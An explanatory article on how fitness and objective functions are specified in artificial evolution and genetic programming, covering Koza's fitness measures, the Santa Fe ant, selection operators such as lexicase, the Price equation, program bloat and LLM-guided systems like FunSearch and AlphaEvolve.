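# Fitness and objective functions in artificial evolution: how they are specified, where they sit, and what evolved agents optimise

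## What fitness and objective mean in an evolving system

Artificial evolution is a way of breeding programs, designs and robot controllers. A computer starts with a population of candidates, copies some more often than others, and makes small random changes to the copies. After many rounds, the population is descended from the candidates that left the most copies. Engineers use the method on problems they cannot solve directly. NASA's ST5 spacecraft carried an antenna whose shape was evolved this way, and Eiben and Smith call it the first computer-evolved hardware in space in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. Other researchers use artificial evolution to study evolution itself, in a setting much easier to control than a living population.

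"Fitness" usually means whatever makes some candidates leave more copies than others, and "objective" usually means what the process is supposed to achieve, though both words are used for several different things. Someone who only wants a good antenna can often confuse the two without trouble. Confusing them is more likely to cause trouble when the candidates are agents, things that sense and act, because an agent may also have something inside it that could reasonably be called an objective.

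### The evolutionary loop

Each candidate exists in two forms. The genotype is the data that the computer copies and alters, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or a tree of program instructions. The phenotype is what that data builds, such as an antenna, an equation or a neural network that drives a robot. An agent's controller also has to run before it can be scored, because the score depends on how it behaves. Eiben and Smith describe the sequence for robots as genotype, phenotype, behaviour, fitness. They add that behaviour depends on many outside factors, so the same genotype can do well on one trial and badly on the next.

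They also give a small example, in which a program searches for an equation that fits a set of data. The population is 100 equations represented as trees. To evaluate an equation, the program adds up its prediction errors over all the data points and takes the inverse of the sum as its fitness. It then selects 50 parents, with probability proportional to fitness, and pairs them at random. Each pair produces two children by exchanging random branches (recombination), and a mutation replaces one random branch of each child with a new one. The program keeps the 50 parents and their 50 children, discards the other equations, and repeats the process. Children inherit most of their trees from their parents, but not their fitness scores, so the program evaluates each child separately.

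In this machinery, only the mapping from genotype to phenotype and the fitness function depend on the problem. The fitness function is the written rule that gives each candidate a score. The selection operator uses only these scores to set the number of offspring, so it would run unchanged on antennas or timetables. It therefore cannot favour a quality that makes no difference to a candidate's score, however much the experimenter cares about it.

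Evolution does not require a scoring step. Eiben and Smith quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett as saying that variation, heredity and selection together must produce evolution. A population can have all three without anyone computing a score.

### Fitness measured and fitness assigned

Biologists determine fitness after reproduction, by counting or estimating offspring. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* defines the fitness of a genotype as proportional to the average number of offspring of an individual that carries it.

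If fitness is just the number of offspring an organism leaves, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is merely true by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology respond by treating fitness as a disposition, like fragility. On this view, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring there. A fit organism can therefore have no offspring through bad luck, just as a fragile glass may never break.

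Pinning the disposition down mathematically has proved awkward. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one lineage has two offspring per parent every year while another alternates between one and three. Both average two. But if the parents die after breeding, the steady lineage multiplies by four every two years and the alternating one only by three. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey proposed a definition that registers the difference, because it takes a long-run rate of growth:

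$$F = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\prod_i N_i(t)^{p_i}\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here i indexes the possible lines of descent from an individual, pᵢ is the probability of each, and Nᵢ(t) is the size of that line at time t. Pence and Ramsey write the same average as an integral of logarithms over all the lines. F is 2 for the steady lineage and √3, about 1.73, for the alternating one. Even this formula has problems in some cases, such as when every possible line eventually dies out and F is zero, and biologists and philosophers are still revising the concept of fitness. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) proposes a new definition that draws on the formal link between natural selection and probabilistic inference.

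A cruder measure of fitness is enough for a computer run that stops after a few hundred generations. This measure, realised fitness, is the expected number of surviving descendants that a candidate leaves in the system as it actually runs.

According to Eiben and Smith, an observer of nature measures fitness after selection and reproduction, whereas in an evolutionary algorithm fitness is fixed in advance and drives them. A biologist's error in measuring fitness therefore doesn't affect how the organisms breed, but an engineer who writes the wrong formula changes which candidates breed. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), a literature review, warns that a fitness function may contain unintended loopholes and its designer's preconceptions about the form of the solution. It also denies that nature has an objective evaluation function, which seems right and is one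 reason to be careful when using a term from one field in the other.

### Breeding and natural selection

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain the engineer's version with horse breeding. A breeder who wants speed mates the fastest horses, and a fitness function automates that choice. For a legged robot, it might be how far the robot walks before falling, and the algorithm then breeds from the controllers that walked furthest. This is explicit fitness, which a fitness function sets before reproduction and which determines which individuals reproduce.

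Lehman and colleagues describe the other mode as having no target and no fitness function. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves inside a simulated computer and evolve through copying errors. They compete for processor time and for memory to write their offspring into, and only some last long enough to reproduce. Their fitness is implicit, and an observer can measure it only afterwards, because the organisms reproduce by their own actions under the rules of their world. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is the classic case.

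Selection can work without a separate fitness score even when agents are not self-copying code. For example, Bedau and Seymour (1995), in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*, studied agents in a two-dimensional world with a periodically renewed resource. An agent's survival and reproduction depend on how well it finds the resource and on its metabolism.

Authors use different terms for the same distinction. In *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, Channon and Damper (2000) use "artificial" and "natural" selection, and note that Norman Packard had earlier called these extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, quotes Ray's complaint that under artificial selection "the organisms are not free to invent their own fitness functions." Ray meant the ways organisms come to exploit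 one another, which no programmer writes down. His use of "fitness function" is therefore nearly the opposite of an engineer's, and the two meanings cause a good deal of confusion.

Real systems do not always fit neatly into one category. Channon and Damper describe a 1987 experiment in which Sannier and Goodman put simple programs on a grid with food. Each individual had a "strength" that rose when it ate and fell with every time step. An individual reproduced when its strength rose above one threshold and died when it fell below a lower one. Strength could be called a fitness function because the experimenters set the thresholds, but nothing ranked the individuals, and the food available to each depended on what the others had eaten.

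Two ways of life appeared that nobody had specified. Farmers stayed in one of the two areas where food grew. Nomads circled the grid to pass through each area in its good season, and they needed the farmers because an area that nobody grazed produced less food later. Channon and Damper regard the selection here as partly natural and credit the natural part with producing the two types. Avida mixes natural and artificial selection in a different way. Its programs copy themselves, but the experimenter can speed up the copying of those that solve set problems.

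Breeding can also work without a numerical score. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes an art project in which a multimodal language model judges the candidates, usually by choosing between two at a time, with no overall cost function. Like the horse breeder, the model is still outside the candidates and chooses among them before they reproduce. But the term "fitness function" fits this process poorly, because no written rule gives each candidate a score.

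### The red-berry forager

An invented example helps separate the senses of "objective". Suppose each forager in a population lives alone for 100 time steps on its own copy of a small grid, starting with 100 units of energy. Moving uses one unit per move, and standing still uses none. Red and blue berries are scattered at random. A red berry yields 10 units, a blue one yields nothing, and nothing else on the grid is red. The forager can see the colours of nearby cells but cannot detect nutrition.

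At the end of each forager's life, a separate routine reads its remaining energy. The selection operator makes two slightly mutated copies of each forager in the half of the population with the most energy, then discards the old generation. After several hundred generations, nearly every forager carries the same rule: if something red is in view, move towards it, and otherwise wander.

What is this forager's objective? There are four things the question could be about.

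The designer's intention is what the person who built the system wants evolution to produce, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For example, the designer may want a forager that is good at finding food, and probably never thought about colour. The designer also may not have decided whether the forager should cope with a grid that has other kinds of berries. Even when an intention is vague in this way, the designer can still judge the result by it.

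The fitness function is energy at the end of life. For a forager that makes m moves and eats b red berries it comes to

$$f = 100 - m + 10b$$

In optimisation, "objective function" means a rule of this kind. The code reads only the energy level, so it contains no term for colour and does not measure how well the forager would do on any other grid.

Realised fitness depends on f but is not the same as f. A forager that ends with 140 units leaves two offspring if the median is 120, and none if the median is 160. Luck also matters, since a poor forager may start beside a cluster of berries. The realised fitness of "approach red" is therefore an average over the grids that its carriers might get. It also depends on anything else in the system that affects who leaves copies, including effects that the designer overlooked.

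*Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) reviews systems in which robots evolve while they work and pass genotypes to one another when they meet. In these systems, the written objective supplies only part of the selection pressure. A robot that meets more robots has more chances to spread its genotype, so selection can favour seeking out encounters as well as doing the task.

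The internal objective is a criterion represented inside an agent, which the agent uses to compare and choose actions. Many evolved agents have none, and the forager may well be one of them. A rule that maps "red on the left" to "step left" compares nothing. A more elaborate forager might estimate, for each move open to it, how much red it would then see, and take the move with the highest estimate. That forager does have an internal objective, and the objective concerns red; energy and offspring do not figure in it. On this grid an onlooker might have trouble telling the two foragers apart. (Agents that learn during their lives raise a further possibility, since they may inherit an evolved reward function that tells the learning process which experiences to seek.)

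For either forager, red is a proxy, meaning a quantity that correlated with fitness where the agent evolved but may not elsewhere. In a grid with nutritious blue berries, for example, red would no longer correlate with fitness.

### Where the evaluator sits

The forager's fitness function, f, is part of the evaluator, the code that runs a candidate and computes its score. It is separate from both the environment, which is the grid with its berries and energy rules, and the agent, which is the forager with its rule about red. Eiben and Smith describe such a function as an "external function" that the user supplies to the algorithm. The forager cannot sense its score, and nothing on the grid depends on the score while the forager is alive.

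Suppose the designer changes only the evaluator, so that it counts how many different cells a forager visited. The berries still feed as before, and every living forager would still make the same moves on the same grid. But different foragers would have offspring, and after enough generations the population will consist of explorers that eat only when they happen upon a berry. Now suppose the designer keeps the original evaluator but swaps the colours, so that the blue berries feed and the red ones do not. The formula is the same, but the scores of foragers that approach red fall sharply.

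Energy causes some confusion here because it is both a quantity in the world, which berries raise and movement lowers, and the number that the evaluator reads at the end. In Sannier and Goodman's grid, strength is only a quantity in the world. The grid's rules turn it directly into births and deaths, and no separate evaluator compares individuals' totals.

An evaluator can also be physically inside the agent. The robot collectives that Bredeche and colleagues review have no central authority that could know every robot's fitness. When such a system has a written objective, each robot computes its own performance on board, from counts such as resources collected or collisions, and shares the result when it mates. That alone does not make the score an internal objective, because the robot uses it to compare genotypes and its controller may never use it to steer.

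## How a fitness function is written in genetic programming

The forager's designer could write its fitness function in one line because remaining energy was already a number. Writing one is harder in genetic programming, the branch of artificial evolution in which the candidates are computer programs. Whoever sets up a run has to state in code what a good program would do, usually without knowing what its code would look like.

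McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, trace genetic programming to Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing compared the search for a teachable machine to evolution, with the "judgment of the experimenter" in place of natural selection. They note that he did not have a computed fitness function in mind. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described the aim as telling the computer what to do, not how to do it. John Koza's 1992 book, also called *Genetic Programming*, gave the field its standard form, in which the fitness function specifies most of what the computer is meant to do.

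### Program trees and fitness cases

A program in Koza's style is a tree. The leaves are terminals, such as the variable x, a constant, or an instruction like "turn left" that takes no arguments. The inner nodes are functions, which act on what their branches return. The tree for x² + x has five nodes. The plus sign at the top joins a multiplication node, which has two x leaves, to a third x leaf. Recombination swaps branches between two such trees, as in the equation-fitting example above. McDermott and O'Reilly point out that the algorithm treats trees as data when it cuts and splices them and as code when it runs them.

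Before a run, according to Koza and Poli's *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, the user must supply the terminals, the functions, the fitness measure, the control parameters, and a rule for when to stop and what to report as the result. The terminals and functions determine which programs are possible. If addition is the only function and the terminals are x and some constants, every tree computes a straight line, so evolution can't produce x² + x whatever the fitness measure. A designer can therefore rule out the intended program before any program is scored.

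The evaluator scores a program by running it on a set of fitness cases. Each case is one input, together with whatever the evaluator needs to judge the output. For an equation, that is a value of x and the correct answer. For a controller, it might be one starting position in one simulated room.

### Koza's four measures

Koza described fitness in four forms, each calculated from the one before.

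Raw fitness is the score in the natural units of the problem, such as metres walked or total error. High values are good in some problems and bad in others. Standardised fitness, s, converts raw fitness so that lower values are always better and, where possible, the best score is zero. If raw fitness is an error, s is the same number, and if it is a count of successes, s is the maximum possible count minus the actual count.

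Adjusted fitness turns s into a number between 0 and 1, with higher values better:

$$a = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

Normalised fitness is a candidate's share of all the adjusted fitness in the population:

$$n_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The adjustment stretches the differences among good candidates. Cutting an error from 10 to 9 raises the adjusted fitness from 0.091 to 0.1, while cutting it from 1 to 0 raises the adjusted fitness from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a population has three programs, two with an error of 4 and one with no error. Their adjusted fitnesses are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, so the perfect program has a normalised fitness of 5/7. If parents are drawn in proportion to normalised fitness, it will supply about five of every seven parents.

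None of this changes how the candidates rank. It matters only when selection uses the sizes of the scores, and many selection operators use only which of two scores is better. For the same reason, software has not kept the four forms strictly separate. The documentation page *Class KozaFitness*, from the Java toolkit ECJ, describes a class that treats raw and standardised fitness as one number. The class stores the standardised value but prints the adjusted one, so a user watching a successful run sees fitness rise while the stored number falls.

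### Two wrong answers to x² + x

Choosing the raw score is harder than converting it from one of Koza's forms to another, which is routine. For example, the target might be x² + x, with fitness cases x = −1, 0, 1 and 2. Candidate A computes x² and candidate B computes 2x, so neither is correct.

| x | Target | A: x² | Error of A | B: 2x | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
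| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If raw fitness is the sum of the absolute errors, A and B tie at 4. If it is the sum of the squared errors, A is better, with 6 to B's 8, because squaring gives more weight to larger errors and B has two errors of 2. If it is the number of exact hits, B is better, with 2 to A's 1.

The target formula, x² + x, doesn't determine which of these measures is correct, so the designer has to choose one. Someone who needs a rough approximation everywhere has reason to square the errors, because one large miss could ruin the result. Someone evolving a logic circuit would count hits, because each output is either right or wrong. The choice affects which partly correct programs become parents, long before any program is fully correct.

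The choice of cases has a similar effect. Without x = −1, the absolute errors sum to 3 for A and 2 for B, the squared errors to 5 and 4, and B now wins on all three measures. Nor does a perfect score identify the target. The program

$$x^2 + x + x(x+1)(x-1)(x-2)$$

has no error on any of the four cases, because the extra term is zero at each of them. At x = 3 it gives 36, where the right answer is 12. (The designer may also not want a single total at all. Lexicase selection, which belongs with the selection operators in the next section, compares candidates one case at a time.)

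In *Evolving Dynamic Fitness Measures for Genetic Programming*, Ragalo (2018) reviewed existing fitness measures and concluded that no single one is best for every problem. Ragalo then tested two ways of changing the measure from one generation to the next. In one, a genetic algorithm searched for a good sequence of measures, and in the other, genetic programming evolved a formula that combined them. Both outperformed ordinary genetic programming with a fixed measure on the problems tested, and the combined formulas did better than the sequences. The measures selected for early generations tended to encourage exploration, while those selected for later generations tended to refine what the search had already found.

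In Ragalo's runs, the rule for choosing parents may differ between early and late generations, although the user wants the same program throughout. This makes it easier to see a fitness function as a way to guide the search. It need not describe the finished program, and the function that describes that program best may guide the search poorly.

### The artificial ant

Koza's best-known test with an agent is the artificial ant. The ant lives on a 32 by 32 grid, and when it walks off one side it reappears on the other. A winding line of food, the Santa Fe trail, crosses the grid. Wilson and Kaur (2013), in *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve*, count 144 cells in the trail, of which 89 hold a food pellet and 55 are gaps. The ant starts in the top left corner, facing east.

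Its programs use three terminals (move forward, turn left, turn right) and three functions. One function, IfFoodAhead, runs its first branch if the next cell holds food and its second branch otherwise. The other two run their branches in order, one with two branches and the other with three. Each move or turn uses one unit of energy, and sensing food uses none. The program repeats until the energy runs out or no food is left.

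One very short program is "if food is ahead, move; otherwise turn right". An ant with this program follows an unbroken line of food round any corner, but at the first gap it turns on the spot until it runs out of energy. Better programs need a routine for searching beyond a gap and finding the trail again.

Raw fitness is the number of pellets eaten, so standardised fitness is 89 minus that number. The energy limit is also part of the specification, and researchers have not agreed on it. Wilson and Kaur found limits of 400, 600 and 615 in the literature, with 600 the most common. An ant that already knew the route would need about 165 actions, one for each cell and one for each of the 21 turns. A limit of 400 therefore leaves roughly 235 actions for looking around at gaps, and a limit of 600 leaves 435. An ant that takes 500 actions to eat all the pellets solves the problem under the 600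 limit but not under the 400 limit.

The pellet count also measures things the designer may not have intended. Wilson and Kaur generated 90,000 random programs and found that average fitness rose with the number of different cells a program visited. Among random programs, then, the count partly measures how much ground the ant covers, whether or not it follows the trail. Because every program is tested on the same trail, a single fitness case, the count also cannot distinguish an ant that can follow trails in general from one that can follow only this trail.

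In DEAP-er's *Artificial Ant Problem*, an example from a Python library, the evaluator is three lines long. It turns the tree into a runnable routine, runs it on the simulated ant, and returns the number of pellets eaten. That number is stored in the same simulated ant that provides the moves and the food sensor. The program can't use its score, but only because no terminal or function reads the count.

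HeuristicLab's *PROBLEM ArtificialAnt* has a similar separation. The file first defines what an ant program may contain. A later block, under the keyword MAXIMIZE, runs the ant for 400 steps and returns the food eaten. According to a comment beside it, the keyword could also be MINIMIZE. Evolution would then favour ants that avoided food.

A designer could add a terminal that returns the ant's pellet count. The ant could then, for example, switch to a wider search after its fortieth pellet. It would perceive the count, but the count would be an internal objective only if the program also used it to compare possible actions.

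### Putting several aims into one score

Designers often want more than one thing. The most common addition in genetic programming is a penalty for size, because evolved programs tend to swell, for reasons that belong with selection. If L is the number of nodes in the tree and c is a constant chosen by the designer, the penalised score is

$$s' = s + cL$$

With absolute error on the earlier example, the correct program has no error and five nodes, so it scores 5c. Candidate A has an error of 4 and three nodes, so it scores 4 + 3c. The single leaf x has an error of 6 and scores 6 + c. If c is 0.1, the correct program wins easily. If c is above 1.5, the single leaf beats it, and the search favours a wrong answer that the designer would reject. The constant determines how much extra error is acceptable to remove one node, and few designers could say in advance how much they would accept.

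Wilson and Kaur report Langdon and Poli's finding that the average fitness of ant programs rises with their size. A penalty on size will therefore conflict with the pellet count for at least part of the search, even if a short solution exists.

A fitness function can also reward speed. Langdon and Poli (1998) changed the problem so that the ant had to follow the trail in roughly the right order and find food quickly. They also tried including speed in the fitness function, either as a term added to the score or as a second objective. With the improved training function, a simple genetic programming system performed about three times better, although the intended result, an ant that clears the trail, was much the same as before.

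The two ways of including speed behave differently. Suppose one ant eats all 89 pellets in 590 steps, a second eats 80 in 300 steps, and a third eats 83 in 500 steps. A weighted sum might score each ant as pellets minus w times steps. The first ant then beats the second only if w is below about 0.031. The third ant can never get the highest score, because it beats the second only if w is below 0.015 and beats the first only if w is above 0.067.

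Pareto ranking does not need the weight. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three ants dominates another, so all three share the top rank. An ant that ate 75 pellets in 400 steps would rank lower, because the second ant beats it on both objectives. The algorithm gives first rank to every undominated candidate, then second rank to the undominated candidates among the rest, and so on.

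Pareto ranking keeps a range of compromises in the population and lets the designer choose among them at the end, after seeing how the evolved ants behave. But it also protects some useless candidates. An ant that stands still eats nothing but takes no time, and any ant that eats takes longer, so no ant dominates it. Designers who use Pareto ranking often need an extra rule to keep such specialists from filling the population.

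### When a language model proposes the changes

The systems described so far vary programs at random, without using their scores or any information about what the programs are for. Since 2023, several groups have replaced these random changes with a large language model that reads existing programs and writes new ones. The user still has to supply an evaluator in code.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One of their problems was to find the largest possible cap set in n dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with no three points in a line, where lines may wrap round the edges. The user wrote a fixed program that built a collection by adding points in order of priority, and an evaluator that checked the collection and returned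 its size. FunSearch evolved only the short function that assigned priorities. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

The FunSearch prompt ordered programs by score but did not include the scores. It normally contained two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a new version for the model to complete. The system also favoured shorter programs when choosing among those with identical scores, which is a mild size penalty applied in selection instead of in the fitness function.

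AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (2025), works on whole files of code. The user must supply an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more named numbers, with higher values better. The user must also supply a complete starting program, which can be crude, and mark the parts open to change with comments. The unmarked code connects those parts to the evaluation function. The user can also include instructions, equations and relevant papers.

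In each cycle, the system builds a prompt from some of the earlier programs in its database. A Gemini model returns edits to the code, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its scores. Slow evaluations can be split into stages, so that a program that fails a quick test never reaches a slower one. The database keeps both high-scoring and varied programs for use in later prompts.

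AlphaEvolve's prompt contains far more information than FunSearch's did. It normally includes the earlier programs' scores and the output from running them, and may include a written description of the problem. When Novikov and colleagues removed the problem-specific context on two of their tasks, results got worse. AlphaEvolve can also use another language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. These grades then become part of the fitness function, either alongside the other scores or as a reason to discard a program.

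AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for such methods by numerical optimisation. The evaluator ran this program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The program had its own loss function, which measured how far its current attempt was from a correct method. The model's edits changed that loss function along with other parts of the search.

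This run therefore had two written objectives. The evaluator's numbers determined which programs survived, while the loss function inside each program guided that program's own search. The two were related, since a loss that guides the search well leads to fewer multiplications, but they were not the same quantity. The red-berry forager that compares its moves by how much red it would see has the same structure, but in this run the inner criterion is the loss function, which anyone can read in the program's file.

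In Koza's system the score affects only which programs reproduce, but in AlphaEvolve it also appears in the prompt, where it can affect the next change. The prompt can also describe what the designer wants, and that description can disagree with the evaluator's code. Suppose the prompt asks for a sorting routine that works on any list, but the evaluator only times it on lists of 100 numbers. The model may well propose general routines, because the request is in its prompt. Selection will still favour whichever routine is fastest on lists of 100, even if it fails on longer lists. A later section covers what happens when evolution exploits such gaps.

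Successors have mostly changed how much a system gets out of each evaluation. ShinkaEvolve, which Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI released in September 2025, rejects proposals too similar to existing programs before evaluating them. It needed only about 150 samples to find a new best arrangement in a circle-packing problem that AlphaEvolve had also attempted. *GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) evolves prompts for a language model, using an evaluator that can return comments as well as a number. It also uses a form of Pareto selection over fitness cases, keeping a prompt as a candidate if it is the best on at least one case.

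Fitness cases also appear in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In one mode, the system evolved programs that searched for a single good construction, and each program was scored on the best construction it found. In another, it evolved programs meant to work for any size of the problem, and the evaluator tested each program on a range of sizes. These tests could not check whether a program also worked on sizes that were not tested.

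In all of these systems the language model's weights stay fixed. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, instead presents a system, TTT-Discover, that trains the model during the search, using reinforcement learning with the score on a single problem as the reward. The evaluator is still outside the program being written, but its scores now change the model that writes the next program.

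## How selection turns scores into offspring

Selection operators differ in how they use scores to choose parents, so two operators can favour different programs given the same population and scores. Breeding then alters the offspring, so a program that is often chosen as a parent may still leave few descendants that work as well as it did.

### Choosing parents

The equation-fitting example above uses fitness-proportional selection, also known as roulette-wheel selection. If three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, the best has a one-half chance of being chosen as a parent. If it scored 97 instead, its chance would be 97%, and nearly every parent would be the same program. Adding 100 to each of the original scores makes the chances 33.0%, 33.3% and 33.7%, so selection barely favours the best candidate, although the gaps between the scores are unchanged.

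Tournament selection uses only the order of the scores. It draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017) gives the probabilities. When no two of the N candidates tie, the candidate of rank j (rank 1 is the best) wins a tournament of size r with probability

$$P_j = \Big(\frac{N-j+1}{N}\Big)^r - \Big(\frac{N-j}{N}\Big)^r$$

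The first term is the chance that every candidate drawn has rank j or worse, and the second is the chance that every one ranks worse than j. With three candidates and tournaments of two, the chances of winning are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 in order of rank, whether the top score is 3 or 97. The designer sets the strength of selection by choosing r. In a population of 100, the best candidate wins about 2% of tournaments of two and about 9.6% of tournaments of ten.

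Both operators need a single number for each candidate, whereas lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the candidate's error on each fitness case separately. As *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) describes it, the operator chooses one parent by shuffling the cases and taking them in turn. At each case it keeps only the remaining candidates with the lowest error. It stops when one candidate is left, or picks at random among the survivors if the cases run out.

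In the x² + x example above, candidate A (x²) and candidate B (2x) have the same summed error. Their errors are also equal at x = 0 and x = 2, so those cases eliminate neither. A is better at x = −1 and B is better at x = 1. The winner depends on which of these two cases comes first, so lexicase picks A or B with equal chance. Squaring the errors put A ahead on the total, but it doesn't affect lexicase because it doesn't change which of two errors is smaller. If each case is scored as a hit or a miss, B always wins, because both programs miss at x = −1 and only B hits at x = 1. The designer therefore still has to choose how to score each case, even though lexicase removes the need to choose how to add the cases up.

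Lexicase can also reject the candidate with the lowest total error. Suppose there are two cases, and three programs have errors of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (1, 1). The third program has the lowest total and would win any tournament against the others. Lexicase never selects it, because one of the two specialists beats it on whichever case comes first. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) says that this tendency to favour specialists increases the diversity of the population.

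When errors are real numbers, exact ties are rare, so the first case often decides the selection by itself. For such problems, according to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), researchers use a variant called epsilon-lexicase, which also keeps candidates that come within a small tolerance of the best. In the example with two specialists, a tolerance of 1 raises the generalist's chance of selection from zero to one without changing any program's errors. The generalist now survives the first case and wins on the second, whatever the order.

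### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that relates the number of offspring to changes in a population. It follows any trait that can be given a number, z:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here w is the number of offspring a parent leaves, and a bar marks an average over the parents. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term covers everything that happens in transmission, such as mutation, and its Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring.

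Suppose half the parents have trait value 1 and leave three offspring each, while the other half have trait value 0 and leave one each. The average number of offspring, w, is 2 and the average trait value, z, is 0.5. The average of w times z is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing this by the average number of offspring gives 0.25. If offspring match their parents exactly, the second term of the Price equation is zero and the mean trait value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting the offspring directly gives the same result, since three of every four have trait value 1.

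Now suppose mutation removes the trait from one in three offspring of the parents that have it. The selection term is still 0.25, but the transmission term is −0.25, so the mean trait stays at 0.5.

The fitness function does not appear in the equation. It matters only because it influences w, which also depends on the selection operator and luck. The equation also holds when the trait doesn't cause the extra offspring. In the red-berry world, the habit of approaching red spreads because its carriers leave more copies, but a mutation with no effect will also spread for a while if it happens to arise in an excellent forager. The equation is an identity, true of any population with parents and offspring, so it can't predict w. It is used to separate the effect of selection in a generation from the effect of copying.

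### Effective fitness and programs that grow

In 1995, Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf defined a program's effective fitness as its score discounted by the chance that crossover (recombination) or mutation breaks its offspring. A program that scores 10 but has intact offspring only half the time has an effective fitness of 5. One that scores 8 and has intact offspring 90% of the time has an effective fitness of 7.2. Under fitness-proportional selection, the first program becomes a parent more often, but the second leaves more working copies and takes over the population.

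Nordin and Banzhaf used this idea to explain why evolved programs swell. Much of the added code does nothing, such as a large branch that the program multiplies by zero. If crossover cuts a program at a random point, the cut is more likely to fall harmlessly in useless code when there is more of it. In symbols,

$$f_{\text{eff}} = f\Big(1 - p_c\,d\,\frac{L_e}{L}\Big)$$

where p_c is the chance that crossover happens, d is the chance that a cut in working code does damage, L_e is the amount of working code and L is the total length. Take a program with 20 working nodes, a crossover rate of 0.9, and d equal to 1. With no padding, its offspring survive intact 10% of the time. With 20 useless nodes added, the figure is 55%, and with 180 it is 91%. The score is the same throughout. A designer who wants short programs therefore needs a size penalty large enough to outweigh this advantage.

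Rival accounts give padding no protective role. Langdon and Poli pointed out that many more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour. Once improvements become rare, a search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore mostly find longer ones. Terence Soule and James Foster proposed "removal bias" in 1998. A swap usually leaves a program working only if the removed branch lies inside useless code, and such branches tend to be small. The incoming branch can be any size, so the offspring that still work are larger on average than their parents.

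Stephen Dignum and Poli later proposed that programs grow because of how their sizes are spread. Swapping branches leaves the average size unchanged but produces many tiny programs. These usually score badly, so selection removes them, and the remaining parents are larger than average. This can't explain growth in a system that uses only mutation, whereas the protection account can, provided the mutations are often harmful. The protection account also predicts that padding should lose its advantage if breeding rarely does damage. Several of these processes may well operate in the same run, and researchers have not settled on a single cause.

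### Survival of the flattest

Organisms whose offspring are easily harmed by mutation should be at the greatest disadvantage when mutation is frequent. Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this in 2001 with digital organisms in Avida. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the dominant organism from the high-mutation population. They then made the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster organism won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

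*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* re-examines the experiment and attributes the result to adaptation to high mutation rates, which had produced organisms that were less fit but very robust. The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as the height of a landscape over all possible genotypes. The fast organisms were on steep peaks, where most mutations greatly reduced fitness, while the slow ones were on lower, flatter ground.

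A small calculation shows why the outcome switches. Suppose a fast organism makes 1.5 copies in the time a slow one makes 1. A mutation at any of 50 sites kills a copy of the fast organism, while only 20 sites are vital in the slow one. If each site mutates with probability u, the numbers of living copies are

$$1.5\,(1-u)^{50} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)^{20}$$

At u = 0.5% these come to 1.17 and 0.90, so the fast organism wins. At u = 2% they come to 0.55 and 0.67, so the slow one wins. The two values are equal at about u = 1.3%. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* uses the term "critical mutation rate" for such a threshold, above which a population can no longer stay on the higher peak but can on a flatter one.

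The effect also appears outside Avida. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* mentions a later extension to phage, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, the share of lethal mutations fell as a population of networks evolved at a high mutation rate.

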